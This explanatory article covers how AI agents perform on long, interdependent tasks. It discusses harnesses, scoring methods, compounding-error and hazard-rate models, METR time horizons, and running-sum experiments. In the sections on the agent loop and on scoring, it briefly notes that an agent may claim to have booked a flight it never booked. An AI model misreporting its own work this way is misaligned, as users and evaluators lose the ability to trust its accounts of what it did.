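# How well AI agents carry out long tasks with many interdependent parts

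## What a long, interdependent task is and how success is scored

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result, until it stops or someone stops it. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and act in software by opening files, sending e-mail, running code and clicking through web pages. Others use related models to control robots. Companies and researchers now give agents work that would take a skilled person hours, with uneven results. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of short desktop tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses tasks with interdependent steps, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The same model, in its best setting, finished 20.6% of them. The two tests differ in many ways besides length, so the gap between the scores does not measure the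 effect of length alone.

### How an agent works

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that a language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop of actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or reading a file. After a tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. The loop does not guarantee that this message is true, so an agent may report that it has booked a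 flight when it has not.

The prompt grows with every pass. Models handle text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and each model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can consider at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional work, likewise checks after each tool result whether the history has passed a threshold. Compaction lets the agent keep running, but the agent loses any condition omitted from the shortened history unless it looks that condition up again.

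The harness controls what the model sees and can do, so a score measures the two together. Anthropic, which makes Claude, makes this point in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could make one tool call per step and 18.2% when it could send several at once. The gap is about five tasks out of 108, so some of it may be chance.

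### A business trip as a graph of subtasks

Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange her trip to a client meeting in Vienna and fill in the expense sheet. She wants to arrive the evening before and spend less than €900 in total. The agent can use her e-mail, her calendar, a booking site and a spreadsheet. These form an interconnected environment, in which an action in one place changes what is possible or correct in another.

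The work can be drawn as a graph in which each subtask is a point and an arrow runs from subtask A to subtask B when B needs A's result or must stay consistent with it. This relation is called a subtask dependency. The graph starts as a chain. The agent gets the place and time (Tuesday at ten) from the client's e-mail, then checks the calendar to see whether the manager can leave on Monday, and only then can it search for flights. If the agent gets the date wrong, the later steps will be wrong too. Long chains fail more often than short ones because each step can fail.

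After the calendar check, the graph splits into two parallel branches, the flight and the hotel. The agent can book them in either order, but they must share the same city, night and budget. A cheap flight and a cheap hotel may each be sensible but incompatible, for instance if the flight lands at midnight and the reception desk closes at ten. Agents often fail on the shared budget. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) attributes 45% of a simple agent's failures on a travel-planning test to budget constraints. The departure and return days typically used 40 to 50% of the money, so splitting it evenly across the days did not work. The branches meet again in the expense sheet, which needs both prices, and in a note that tells the client when the manager arrives.

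Then the client writes again to move the meeting to Wednesday. The agent has made no mistake, but the flights, the hotel night, the calendar entries, the prices in the sheet and the note to the client are now out of date. The client's address and the project code are still correct. The agent has to notice the message, change its plan, update what the new date affects and leave the rest alone. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests a related situation where a main agent hands out parts of a task to helper agents. Nine agents completed 26.0% of tasks on average when the helpers' results arrived while the main agent was still working, compared with 29.7% when the results came in batches. The drop is small, but all nine agents showed it.

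Test designers now build such structures on purpose. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone whose e-mail, calendar and cab service keep changing while the agent works. For each task, human annotators drew a graph of the required actions and the outside events. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend replies with another time. Each simulated phone holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of content, more than many context windows can hold, so the agent has to search for what it needs.

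An expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0 is even closer to the Vienna trip. The agent follows a policy guide, gathers receipts from e-mail and charges from a bank site, and recovers the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new e-mail changes the work midway, and the agent needs the user's answer to resolve one inconsistency. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change midway like this, so the overall score reflects little about how well agents handle late changes.

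### What "long" can mean

People measure a task's length by the number of actions it takes, the time a skilled person needs to do it, the agent's run time, or the number of tokens the agent uses. These measures often give different results.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a Berkeley research group that measures AI capabilities, a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage. It is often misread to mean that the agent works alone for two hours, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

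Counts of actions depend on the model and the harness as much as on the task. On the same 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps and produced about 224,000 output tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 averaged 150 calls in 95 steps and produced about 37,000. Token counts are hard to interpret without knowing what they include. These leave out the text that the models read, which can be far larger because the harness resends the history with every call to the model. If each call added 1,000 tokens, the 300th call would carry 300,000, and all 300 together would carry about 45 million. Compaction shortens the history, and caching avoids most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged start of a prompt, as Bolin explains.

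Run time is the hardest of the four to compare across studies. METR does not report it because it varies so much with the company that serves the model and with the exact set-up. OSWorld 2.0 inserts a three-second pause after every action, which adds 16 minutes of waiting over 318 single actions. Run time matters when the task's environment keeps changing while the agent works. In Gaia2, the simulated clock advances while the model generates text, and one task requires the agent to order a cab if colleagues have not replied within three minutes. A news item about an agent that worked through the night reports run time, and readers cannot tell from that alone whether the work was hard.

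A long task also differs from many short ones. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, fifty unrelated trips are not one long task, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

An agent might also have to handle several tasks at once, such as arranging the Vienna trip while answering customers and drafting a report. It would have to leave each job and return to it, and remember to check in for the flight the day before. Psychologists study the same demands in people as prospective memory (remembering to do something later) and switch costs (time or accuracy lost when changing tasks). Real jobs mix all of this. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and that goals shift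 along the way, whereas most tests use self-contained problems. METR (2026) says the same of its own test suite and adds that most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

### Scoring the trip

A score should be based on what the agent did rather than what it says it did. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, where the agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a shift across the field from judging answers to checking the final state of the agent's workspace.

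Suppose an evaluator runs twenty checks on the Vienna trip after the meeting has moved to Wednesday. Agent A reads the second e-mail and moves the flights, but leaves the hotel booked for Monday night and leaves an old fare in the expense sheet. Agent B never opens the second e-mail.

| Part of the trip | Checks | Agent A meets | Agent B meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: meeting day, hour, address, travel time blocked | 4 | 4 | 2 |
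| Flights: city, outward day, return day, passenger name, fare class | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Hotel: city, night, price limit, invoice name | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expense sheet: project code, currency, amounts match receipts, total under €900 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Note to client: recipient, arrival day, visitor form attached | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Partial credit | 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Full completion | | fail | fail |

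Partial credit is the share of requirements met, while full completion counts a task only if every requirement is met. Agent A earns 90% partial credit, but the manager lands in Vienna on Tuesday evening without a room. Agent B earns 70% even though its trip ends before the meeting begins, because the new date did not affect most of the checks. For example, its expense sheet passes because every amount matches a receipt, even though the receipts are for the wrong day.

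*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on planning trips to the minute. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 85.8 out of 100 on a composite of how feasible its plans were and how well they met the user's wishes. Only 35.0% of its plans were right in every respect, since a single overspend or scheduling clash can invalidate a whole plan.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), a step that repaired over-budget plans raised the share of plans that passed every check from 25% to 35%, while the share of common-sense requirements met fell from about 89% to 81%. The pass rates for whole plans are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that few trips were tested, so the result illustrates the divergence but doesn't measure it precisely.

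Partial credit is still useful, because full completion gives an agent that does nothing the same score as one that misses a final verification. OSWorld 2.0 reports both figures for this reason, with about 27 checkpoints per task. Its best agent earned 54.8% partial credit and 20.6% full completion. Strict scoring is also more vulnerable to errors in the test, since one faulty check can fail an otherwise correct run. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found a case much like the Vienna trip, in which a model was told to push a meeting back two hours. The meeting would then have ended at 18:30, and the task's own rules said no meeting could end after 18:00. The model correctly refused, but the scoring marked it wrong. Full completion is the right measure of whether somebody can hand over the trip and forget about it. Partial credit helps to find out where the work went wrong, but it should be weighted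 by what matters, so that a hotel booked for the wrong night loses more points than a wrong currency symbol.

### Repeated attempts and human baselines

An agent's behavior can vary from run to run. The score usually reported, pass@1, is the average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

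*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimates for a task with c successes in n attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If the agent arranges the Vienna trip correctly in six runs out of eight, then for k = 3 pass@k is 100%, because any three runs include at least one success. Pass^k, the chance that all three runs succeed, is 20/56, or 36%. Both formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, so the tester must cancel the first run's bookings before the second begins. Someone buying a real trip can't reset everything between attempts, so a high pass@k offers little reassurance for tasks that involve purchases.

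An average success rate can also obscure differences between tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and on 25% in all eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, only about 2% of tasks would have succeeded all eight times. The actual figure is probably higher because tasks differ, with some succeeding almost every time and others almost never.

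A human baseline is the measured success or time of people given the same task under stated conditions. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and for most tasks averages the times of the successful attempts. These people lack background knowledge of the work, as a new hire would, so someone already familiar with it would probably need less time. An average of successful times also doesn't show how often people fail, which matters when judging agents. An agent's 20% completion rate is much further below human performance if skilled people complete 95% of the tasks than if they complete 40%. Baselines for long tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. For some tasks, METR uses experts' estimates of the time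 instead.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method measures every aspect of how an agent performs on a long task. Anthropic notes that automated tests are repeatable but can create false confidence if they do not match real use, while monitoring live systems shows real behaviour but provides no reliable answers to score it against. Research on long tasks uses a wider range of methods, each suited to a different question.

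| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How fast should success fall with length, under stated assumptions? | Whether real failures fit the assumptions |
| Controlled experiments | Does one factor, such as length, cause failure by itself? | How often that factor matters in ordinary work |
| Benchmarks | What share of a fixed set of tasks does a given model and harness complete? | Performance on work unlike the set |
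| Simulations and field trials | Can an agent live with the consequences of its own decisions over days or months? | How much of the result was luck, since runs are few |
| Robot trials | Does the performance survive contact with real objects and rooms? | Other homes, objects and workplaces |
| Case reports | What has an agent achieved at least once, and with how much help? | How many similar attempts failed |
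| Records of everyday use | What do people hand over, and how often do they intervene by correcting, clarifying or taking over? | Whether the finished work was right, and how agents would do on tasks that people keep for themselves |

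## Why success falls with length

### Compounding errors

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that errors in different steps are independent and that the agent never repairs one. It then completes the whole task with probability

P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To find the length at which success drops to a chosen rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

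n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 99%, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing one of about 22. With p = 99.9%, those lengths rise to about 693 and 223 steps. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. This improvement is easy to miss on a 10-step test, where success rises from 90% to 99%. On a 300-step task, success rises from 5% to 74%, which can look like a sudden new ability.

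The formula's prediction depends heavily on what counts as a step. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 20.6% of the tasks. If every call had to be right, and 99% of them were, it would have completed fewer than 1%. But many calls only look something up, and the agent can easily repeat a failed search, so an error matters only if it affects the final result.

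### The effect of repair

If the agent checks each step and fixes 90% of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%. The success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. If p is the success rate per step without checks and the checks fix a share r of the errors, the remaining error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r).

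This assumes that checking does no harm. If the same checks also spoil one correct step in 200, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time falls to about 116 steps. Checks also help more when they catch errors early. An agent that finds the wrong date in the Vienna booking before it pays can correct it for free, but it can't correct a non-refundable ticket after buying it. Late repair is also harder because a model's earlier errors can raise its later error rate.

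An agent may also fail to recognize its mistakes. If it has misread the client's e-mail, it can check the flight against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a study of ten agents in which sampling several attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded.

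### Chains, branches and branches that must agree

An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, whether the steps form one chain or two separate branches of ten, because every step must be right. The arrangement does affect partial credit. In a single chain, an early error spoils every step after it, so on average 61% of the steps come out right. With two branches, an error spoils only the later steps in its own branch, and the average is 76%.

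Branches also make failures easier to repair. If the agent can test each branch reliably and redo a failed one once, it completes the task 70% of the time. If it can test only the end of the 20-step chain and redo the whole chain once, it completes the task 59% of the time. Reliably testing each half of the chain and redoing a failed half once would also raise that to 70%, so the gain comes from having an intermediate result to test.

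Branches that must agree, like the Vienna flight and hotel, are harder still. Suppose a trip has six parts, each with a 95% chance of being right. All six are right 74% of the time. If every pair must also fit together, and each pair does so 95% of the time, the 15 added conditions lower the success rate to 34%. Real trips don't need every pair to match, and the conditions overlap, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly such requirements reduce the chance of success.

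TravelPlanner, a test of multi-day itineraries, shows this effect. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models raised the figure to about 10%, and the best combination of such models with external checking programs reached about 65%. These models are old, but the size of the last gain is consistent with the expected benefit of repairing errors. A program that adds up the prices can catch an overspend that the model would miss because it misunderstood the budget.

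The simple formula can also be too pessimistic when errors share a cause. If an agent misreads a date in 5% of runs, gets all 20 steps of a task wrong in those runs, and makes no other errors, then each step has a 5% error rate. The whole task still succeeds in 95% of runs, while the formula gives 36%.

### Ord's half-life model

Because steps are hard to count, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead. His model concerns the hazard rate, the chance that a run fails in the next moment given that it has not failed yet. It assumes that this rate stays constant for every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then falls exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

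S(t) = e^(−λt) = (1/2)^(t/T50)

Here t is the length of the task, λ is the hazard rate and T50 is the 50% time horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The success rate is the same whether one treats an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute parts.

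The model also fixes the relation between horizons at different success rates. At the 80% horizon, T80, the success rate is 0.8 by definition:

(1/2)^(T80/T50) = 0.8

T80/T50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, if an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. By the same rule, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

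Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, even though his had one adjustable number and METR's had two. He did not run a formal test but said that someone should. He also stressed that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

### Testing the ratio on measured horizons

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 50% time horizon will be 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper on time horizons, reported a larger ratio of four to six times. METR's figures for four Claude models give the ratio for individual systems.

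| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1 h 10 min | 11 h 59 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 9 min |

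Ord considered the small gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. The gaps for the later models are much wider, and all are in the same direction.

The individual ratios are still imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon is 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and, as Lee notes, 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is at the edge of what the tasks can measure, since METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so newer ratios may differ.

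The two horizons are also not separate measurements. METR (2026) fits one curve to each model's results and reads both values from it. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon h and a slope β:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

T80/T50 = (1/4)^(1/β)

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, and results anywhere on the curve can change the slope. METR points out that a model can improve on the hardest tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on short tasks therefore account for much of the tenfold gap. A mistake in METR's fitting method also made the slopes too shallow until METR corrected it in March 2026. Opus 4.5's two horizons date from before the correction,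 so the true gap between them is probably somewhat narrower.

### Why the gap is wider than predicted

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. It succeeds on 36% of 8-hour tasks, nearly all of them the easier kind, while an agent with a 3-hour half-life on every task would succeed on 16%. Ord warned in a footnote that a mixture like this would make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it were constant in every task.

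There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) looked at repeated runs by 26 models on METR's tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If length alone set the chance of success and the runs were independent, that would happen only about 60% of the time.

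Another possible reason is that the hazard rate really does fall as a run proceeds. An agent that has understood the task and set up its tools may have got past the most dangerous part. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea in a blog post by fitting Weibull curves, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

S(t) = e^(−(t/a)^κ)

The parameter a sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. The hazard rate falls with time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks.

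For a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/κ), which is 0.28 for κ = 0.9 and 0.15 for κ = 0.6. The 50% horizon is therefore about 3.5 to 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, a range that includes the four- to sixfold gaps in METR's original paper. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Hamilton also used METR's data.

Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he wrote that agents' hazard rates systematically decline. He was still puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of κ for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, because the model's unusually wide gap had led him to expect a much lower value, close to the human one. He suspected noise in the data.

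Weibull curves don't fit clearly better than METR's curves. Hamilton found that Weibull curves fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others. The two kinds of curve agree in the middle, where most of the data is, but differ greatly at very high success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99 times out of 100, is about 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve, so these curves can't yet establish what it is. More data could settle this, but METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

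The gap is also wide partly because human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get harder for models as they get longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where success barely changes with length, a small change in a model's results can also move its horizon a long way.

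The task lengths contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates, made without timing anyone, fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, since METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the newer suite. Such errors flatten the fitted curve, because some easy tasks end up with long times and some hard ones with short times. METR's attempt to correct for this, which is itself very uncertain, lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. That reduces the ratio between the two horizons from about ten to six, which is still twice what the half-life model predicts.

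### What an average cannot reveal about a single run

METR's curves show how often runs succeeded, averaged over many tasks, but not when the failed runs went wrong. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that whenever a curve's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, a set of tasks with constant but unequal hazard rates can produce exactly that curve, and so can tasks with rising hazard rates. All three later models in the table meet this condition. A Weibull fit with κ below 1 is ambiguous in the same way, so Hamilton's results do not establish that the hazard rate falls during a run.

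Running an agent again after a failure helps more if it fails at random than if it consistently fails on particular tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, at least one of three independent attempts at a task will succeed 87.5% of the time. If it instead always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5, that falls to 62.5%.

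Repeated runs of the same task give some of the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t)

If an agent's hazard rate (its risk of failing at each moment, given that it hasn't failed yet) stays constant during a run, the chance that two independent runs at the same task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long with the same hazard rate. This also holds for averages over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The chance that both runs succeed should instead equal the chance of one success at more than twice the length if the hazard rate falls during a run, and at less than twice the length if it rises.

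Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. For the median leading model, the match came at about 1.3 times the length on METR's original suite and 1.4 times on the newer one. On the original suite, all five leading models' results suggested a hazard rate that does not simply fall or stay constant, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. The evidence from the newer suite was weaker, and when he kept only tasks with actual human timings, the results for all ten leading models were compatible with a constant hazard rate.

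Zhao's test weakens the case for a falling hazard rate more than it supports a rising one. It assumes that runs of the same task are independent, but a shared fault in the test set-up could make their results agree too often. It also treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer task. If longer tasks are disproportionately difficult from the start, the data would look the same even if risk did not increase during a run. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because each task appears at only one length. Distinguishing between them requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

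## Experiments that lengthen a task and change nothing else

The easiest way to run one task at several lengths is to repeat the same simple step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and asked them to keep a running sum. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, a model that receives "alarm" and then "coach" should answer 88 and then 57. Each step takes one lookup and one addition. The models are given both the plan (the list of words) and all the knowledge they need (the dictionary), so the experiment isolates execution, the ability to carry out a given plan.

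### How long a running sum lasts

The main test used seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first answer right almost every time, but larger models in both families went more turns without a mistake. Even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the compounding formula, that corresponds to getting at most about 95.5% of steps right.

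The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues checked each answer against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake did not make every later answer wrong. The models were therefore making new mistakes more often, which is the rising hazard rate that METR could not establish from its data.

Sinha and colleagues counted format errors as failures, as well as arithmetic errors. The models broke the required answer format in roughly a tenth of cases. Qwen3 8B did so more often because it wrote out the whole addition instead of only the total.

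Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and kept a running sum, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up each number. The hard part seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result. Models in that experiment wrote down a counter and read it back at every step, and extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than they harmed the work on the current item.

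### Mistakes in the history

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the earlier answers are all correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop when errors are added comes from the errors.

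Both effects appeared in the smaller models. In three much larger ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, length hardly mattered, and accuracy at turn 100 was nearly perfect when the history was free of errors. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

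Self-conditioning cannot explain why unbroken runs ended so early, because the history contains no mistakes before the first one. After making an error on a real task, an agent often has a chance to repair it, but self-conditioning makes the repair less reliable and further errors more likely. It also lowers partial credit.

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first but filled its context window sooner. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Deleting older turns worked much better, but it suits a running sum, which needs only the latest total. An agent arranging the Vienna trip would lose the €900 limit if it deleted the manager's first message.

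*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that a low score on a long task may come from the ordinary compounding of each step's chance of failure, so it doesn't prove that the later steps became harder. A tester can check this by comparing how the agent does on the same later step with its earlier work left as it was and with that work corrected. If the agent does better after the correction, its earlier work was making that step harder.

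### Reasoning before each answer

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, so they may be less inclined to continue a pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Writing out reasoning is not enough by itself, since Gemma3 models still showed self-conditioning when asked to think step by step.

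In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models a whole list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words, while reasoning models managed far more.

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Error rate per step implied by the compounding formula |
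|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | about 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | about 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | about 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | about 1 in 540 |

To limit costs, the researchers used only 20 to 50 samples for these models, so the order of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5 and the others is probably too large to be due to chance. All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* used this kind of task again in October 2026, but with the same Qwen3 models, so it does not update the numbers in the table.

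### What execution leaves out

A working agent would normally write a short program to add up 2,000 numbers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that tools can take over this kind of work, but argue that some steps are too loosely defined to program and that calling the right tools also requires reliable execution. They consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. Their main score also gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it.

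They looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. About 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as repeating an earlier mistake, and they do not show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, since nobody reran the tasks with a corrected history.

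The running-sum task also removes the need to choose a plan. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models at forks in long tasks, where the better choice becomes clear only through later work. On average, accuracy fell as the relevant work extended further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest at the forks where they did worst. Reasoning may therefore help a model follow a plan for thousands of steps but do little to help it choose one.

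### Making realistic tasks longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks that involve real choices. Its test, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. An agent that clicks the same broken button 40 times does not make the task longer.

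HORIZON extends tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds steps that even an ideal agent cannot skip. An agent that has to make a log file writable may first have to make it read-only and check that the change worked. If H is the length of the original task and Δ(s) is the number of actions added by extension level s, the new length is

H(s) = H + Δ(s)

Breadth extension combines several tasks into one request. For example, an agent may have to find out what customers think of a brush and report the cost of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order. The length is then

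H(s) = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₛ + ε(s)

where ε(s) is the extra work of switching between tasks and checking that one has not disturbed another.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in four domains and collected 3,132 runs, of which 36.3% succeeded. The project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lists the number of extension levels in each domain.

| Domain | Extension | Levels | Runs | Success over all levels | Where success fell sharply |
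|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Breadth | 1–4 | 767 | 24.1% | At very low levels |
| Operating system | Depth | 1–8 | 2,146 | 40.3% | At later levels |
| Database queries | Depth | 1–8 | 84 | 36.9% | At later levels |
| Simulated robot arms | Breadth | 1–5 | 135 | 42.2% | From the first increases |

The amount of work each level adds varies by domain. One more level adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task but an entire errand to a web task, so the web agents' early collapse does not show that they tolerate fewer extra actions. The overall success rates are also a poor way to compare domains, since the web and robot tasks cover fewer levels than the other two.

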